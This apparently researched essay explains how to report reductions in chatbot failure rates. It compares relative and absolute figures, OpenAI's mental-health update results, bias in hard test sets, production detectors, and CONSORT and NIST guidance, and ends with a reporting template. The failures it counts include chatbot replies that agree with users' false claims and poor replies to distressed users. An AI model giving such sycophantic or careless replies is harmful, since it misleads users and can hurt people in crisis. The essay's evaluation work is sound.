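When failures are rare, a small test can hardly measure a relative reduction. If the true failure rates were 3% at baseline and 1% in the second set, about 30% of baseline sets of 40 exchanges would contain no failures, and no relative reduction could be calculated. When the baseline did contain a failure, the second set would still contain none two times in three, and the company could report a 100% reduction.

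The percentage change also depends on whether the company counts failures or acceptable replies. When failures fall from 30% to 10%, acceptable replies rise from 70% to 90%, a relative gain of only 29%. When failures fall from 0.3% to 0.1%, acceptable replies rise by 0.2%. The absolute change is the same either way.

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Clinical trial methods for family medicine and primary care* gives the example of a statin study in which 7.9% of untreated patients had a heart attack within five years, compared with 5.5% of those taking the drug. This is a 30% relative reduction and a 2.4-percentage-point absolute reduction, so about 42 people would have to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate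 an effect when they see only the relative figure.

The same guide also explains that an absolute figure isn't enough because an absolute reduction depends on the baseline risk, which varies between populations. A relative reduction usually carries over better from one group to another. The company measured its 20-point reduction with simulated users who kept pressing false claims. If real customers push less and the old chatbot failed them only 3% of the time, no change could prevent more than 30 failures per 1,000 exchanges. A 67% reduction could still hold for them, but only if the new instructions work as well in easy conversations as in hard ones. A developer can check this by measuring both kinds of conversation.

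### Three measurements of one OpenAI update

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its replies to users in distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that responses falling short of the desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less common. The announcement covers self-harm and suicide, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis and mania.

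OpenAI measured each area in three ways. It estimated the failure rate in production traffic (conversations with real users), asked psychiatrists and psychologists to score responses to challenging conversations, and ran an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per area. For the automated evaluation, it published the share of compliant responses, and the last column below shows the failure rate calculated from it.

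| Area | Production traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' scores, compared with GPT-4o | Hard test set, compared with August's GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 65% fewer | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 73% to 8%, or 89% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 23% to 9%, or 61% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 42% fewer (n = 507) | 50% to 3%, or 94% fewer |

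All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the new model responds better than its predecessors. The size of the improvement is much less clear. For mental health, 11% of failures remained on the hard test set, 35% in production traffic and 61% by the clinicians' scores.

OpenAI based its headline on the production figures, which for two of the three areas are lower than the test results. It also published the clinicians' less flattering scores, so readers can see the disagreement. But the announcement's text gives no confidence intervals, and it gives failure rates before and after the update only for the hard test sets.

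Sampling error can't account for most of the spread. If the hard mental health test had 1,000 independent conversations per model, the interval for its 89% reduction would run from about 86% to 91%. The clinicians' result is less precise. The three values of n add up to 1,814, and OpenAI says the experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, so n apparently counts responses from all the models together. If the 677 responses were split evenly between two models and clinicians disliked 50% of GPT-4o's, the interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 26% to 50%. If they disliked only 20%, it would run from about 13% to 57%, which is still well below 89%.

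The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which is older than August's GPT-5, the baseline in the automated evaluation. A company that has released several models can choose which one to measure an improvement against, but the choice here does not obviously make the new model look better. If August's GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o, the clinicians' comparison covered a longer period of progress, yet they found a smaller reduction in failures than the automated evaluation did.

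One possible reason is disagreement among the clinicians. Two clinicians agreed on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of the responses were undesirable, guessing would produce 50% agreement and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If only a fifth were undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28.

Random errors by human scorers make a reduction look smaller, as a model judge's do. Suppose each clinician independently misjudges about 15% of responses, which would produce 74% agreement. If undesired responses truly fell from 50% to 22%, a 56% reduction, the clinicians would record a fall from 50% to about 30%, a 39% reduction. The clinicians' figure may therefore understate the improvement. They may also have disliked responses that the automated evaluation accepted, and agreement rates can't distinguish these explanations. OpenAI could settle much of this by having its model judge and the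 clinicians score the same responses from all three models.

### Hard test sets

OpenAI wanted test conversations that its models would not yet handle well, which is a sensible way to reduce the sample size needed. It warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic, so the fall from 73% to 8% does not mean that 650 failures would be avoided per 1,000 ordinary conversations.

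How a team finds its hard cases can also distort the *relative* reduction. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the test sets around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. Two chatbots might each fail in 5% of all conversations, but in unrelated ones. If a team builds a test from conversations in which the first chatbot reliably fails, the first fails in all of them and the second in only 5%. The second then appears to fail 95% less often, although the two fail equally often overall.

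OpenAI's selection was milder than this, because August's GPT-5 passed 27% of the mental health test and about half of the emotional reliance test. Some of the measured improvement could still come from choosing cases where older models were weak. The addendum's other results fit this explanation. On the two new test sets, failures fell by 90% and 95%. On two older sets about self-harm, where the update was also meant to help, they fell by 47% and 44%:

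| Test set | Failure rate, August | Failure rate, October | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |

OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer, so another possible explanation is that it had already made the easier improvements there. A fairer test would pick cases by topic and difficulty before running either model, or include an equal number of cases chosen because the *new* model fails on them.

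The measured reduction in self-harm failures also depends on the test. On the announcement's test, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell by 61%. The two self-harm rows in the addendum show reductions of 44% and 47%. The addendum measures whether a response contains content that OpenAI's policies disallow, while the announcement refers more broadly to desired behaviour. A company that reported only one of these figures would have to say which definition of failure it used.

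Comparing the hard tests with the production figures gives a rough check of whether a relative reduction carries over. Self-harm failures fell by a similar amount in both, 61% on the test set and 65% in production traffic. In the other two areas, the share of failures remaining in production was about three times as high as the test suggested. A company with only a hard test set should therefore be wary of promising its users the same percentage reduction.

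### Production traffic

Measuring failures in real conversations avoids having to choose test cases, but the relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment. It warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures significantly. To catch a useful share of the real cases, OpenAI also has to accept false alarms.

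A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a reported reduction. Out of a million messages, 100 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the other messages, which adds 200 false alarms. If the chatbot fails on 20% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, there are 20 failures among 290 flagged messages, or 6.9%. Suppose the team then makes the detector more sensitive to borderline language, so that it still finds the same 90 real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other messages. There are now 28 failures among 1,090 flagged messages, or 2.6%. The measured failure rate has fallen by 63% without any change to the chatbot.

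Nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that this happened, but the company says that its definitions and methods are still developing and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. The average failure rate could also fall because a larger share of cases are mild, either because different people use the product or because difficult conversations are moved to another model, which OpenAI had also begun to do. The best protection is to apply one fixed detector and one judge to both periods, then run a sample of the same conversations through both models.

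A comparison of two periods also can't separate the effect of the new model from everything else that changed. OpenAI attributes its 65% reduction for self-harm to both additional safeguards and the improved model, so the figure fairly describes what users experienced but doesn't measure the effect of the model alone.

Readers can't convert the production claims into absolute reductions, because OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind them. If August's GPT-5 failed on 20% of the messages showing signs of psychosis or mania, a 65% reduction would prevent 13 failures per million messages of all kinds. If it failed on 2%, the reduction would prevent 1.3. Either could matter a great deal in a product with so many users, because a single bad response to someone in a crisis can do serious harm, but readers still need to know the actual figure.

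### A percentage with no baseline

OpenAI's next large update of this kind came with less information. It introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can consult in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports these improvements in safe responses:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
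|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The text gives no baseline rates, numbers of conversations or intervals for these results, and "improved by 50%" has at least three possible meanings:

| Meaning of "improved by 50%" | Example | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of safe responses rose by half | 20% to 30% | 13% |
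| The rate of safe responses rose by half | 60% to 90% | 75% |
| The rate of safe responses rose by 50 points | 45% to 95% | 91% |
| Unsafe responses fell by half | 90% to 95% | 50% |

The first meaning is the most natural. It would imply that the earlier system responded safely in at most two thirds of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, because a higher rate could not rise by half without exceeding 100%. A rate that low is plausible for a test designed to be difficult, but readers shouldn't have to work it out. Reporting both systems' failure rates on each test would have removed the ambiguity.

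OpenAI reports two useful checks. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the summaries. The second check matters because a chatbot can reduce one kind of failure by becoming worse at something else. The October 2025 addendum reports a similar check of its update, in which the rate of false answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

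### The rules that exist

The clearest rule about relative and absolute figures comes from medicine. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, *CONSORT 2025* asks researchers to report the number of participants analysed in each group, each group's result, and both the absolute and the relative effect with intervals. One of its examples of good practice compares early and delayed treatment of newborn babies:

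| | Early treatment | Delayed treatment | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or oxygen dependence | 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) | 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7) |

A chatbot developer could copy this layout and change only the labels. The guide also warns against the common error of giving a separate interval for each group but none for the difference between them.

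It also recommends that researchers explain why a trial ended, and it cites evidence that is relevant to any small test. In a review of 143 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, the median trial had recorded only 66 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The median relative risk was 0.47, which means the treatment appeared to cut the risk by more than half. The trials with the fewest events tended to report the largest effects. The company's two sets contain 16 failures in total.

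Even in medicine, many researchers do not follow these rules. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites earlier reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both absolute and relative effects. A written standard therefore achieves little unless editors, regulators or customers insist on it.

Guidance on AI evaluation is newer, and none of the documents below obliges a company to publish more than a percentage. NIST released a draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guidelines are voluntary and cover choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST has since drafted AI 200-2, a guide for organisations that build their own evaluations. Comments closed on October 6, according to *NIST Seeks Comments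 on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from ANSI, the US body that coordinates voluntary standards.

AI 800-3, a report by Keller and colleagues, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on similar ones. It is more a statistical toolkit than a set of rules, and it asks evaluators to state which of the two they are estimating and what they assume. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, adds that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population of questions. AI 800-3 recommends *generalized linear mixed models*, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each model's capability. In tests with 22 language models on three established benchmarks, these often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions. A company with eight conversations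 per version has little data to check those assumptions.

The most detailed international guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, calculate the necessary sample size where possible, run each item several times and check model judges against human scores on a representative sample. It also recommends using the same criteria and judge for both versions in a comparison.

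However, the document excludes *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. One example is a test of how often a chatbot agrees with false claims. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for when an improvement counts as large.

Its general advice on dividing data can fit a small test poorly. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust the test and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. With 40 exchanges, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final result. It calls these shares a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more, but it does not suggest a minimum. It also accepts standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals without saying which methods work when there are few items or few failures.

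The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) is closer to what readers of an announcement need. It proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. It also proposes that evaluators publish the judge's prompt and version, report how much humans checked its verdicts, and disclose any relationship with the developer. In its example, a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks has an interval from 74% to 89%, which matches Wilson's method.

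The institute then suggests comparing two models by whether their intervals overlap. This test is convenient but too strict. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, far below the usual threshold of 0.05. Following the medical rule and reporting an interval for the reduction itself avoids this problem.

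The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. The international network notes that the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. However, signing the code is voluntary, and these requirements do not determine how a company words a public claim about its chatbot.

### A template for small evaluations

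A company could combine the medical rule on effects with the AI guidance on judges and add the details that small conversational tests need. The table below does this for the invented company, assuming that failures were spread over the conversations in the pattern analysed earlier, that the company planned 40 exchanges per version and tried only one rewrite, and that nobody checked the judge. All intervals are at the 95% level and allow for a design effect of 2.2, roughly what this pattern implies.

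| Item | In the announcement | In a full report |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Before and after | The same model with the old and the rewritten instructions |
| Definition of failure | — | The reply agrees with a user's false claim |
| Counts | — | 12 of 40 exchanges, then 4 of 40 |
| Failure rates | — | 30% (14% to 53%), then 10% (3% to 31%) |
| Absolute reduction | — | 20 points (from a 5-point rise to a 45-point fall) |
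| Relative reduction | 67% | 67% (from a 57% rise to a 93% fall) |
| Conversations and runs | — | Eight conversations of five exchanges per version, each run once |
| Failures in each conversation | — | 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, then 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Judge | — | A language model, with its version and prompt attached |
| Judge's measured errors | — | Not measured, so the rates are uncorrected |
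| Window and stopping rule | — | Every exchange counted; 40 per version planned in advance |
| Other versions tried | — | None |
| Source of scenarios | — | Written by the company's staff, with different scenarios for each version |
| Effects on other behaviour | — | Not tested |
| Who ran the test | — | The company |

The intervals are rough and, with only eight conversations per version, probably still too narrow. Even so, they show that the results are consistent with anything from more failures than before to almost none. The rows on the judge and the scenarios describe problems that the intervals don't account for. For example, if the second set of scenarios happened to be easier, the new instructions may have had nothing to do with the lower rate.

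Writing "not measured" in a row is better than leaving the row out. A reader who sees "not measured" beside the judge's errors knows that the reported figures could be too high or too low, and a competitor or regulator knows what to ask for. The company should also attach the transcripts and the score for each exchange, if privacy allows, so that others can apply a different judge or statistical method without repeating the conversations.

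The company may object that nobody will read a table with fifteen rows. The table can go in an appendix, and the announcement itself needs only a few sentences:

*In eight test conversations with each version, a model judge marked 12 of 40 replies as failures under the old instructions and 4 of 40 under the new ones. We have not checked the judge against human scores. The test is too small to show whether the chatbot will fail less often in use.*

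If there is room for only one line, "failures fell from 12 in 40 replies to 4 in 40" is only a few words longer than "a 67% reduction in failures". Readers can calculate the percentage from it and see how little data there was.
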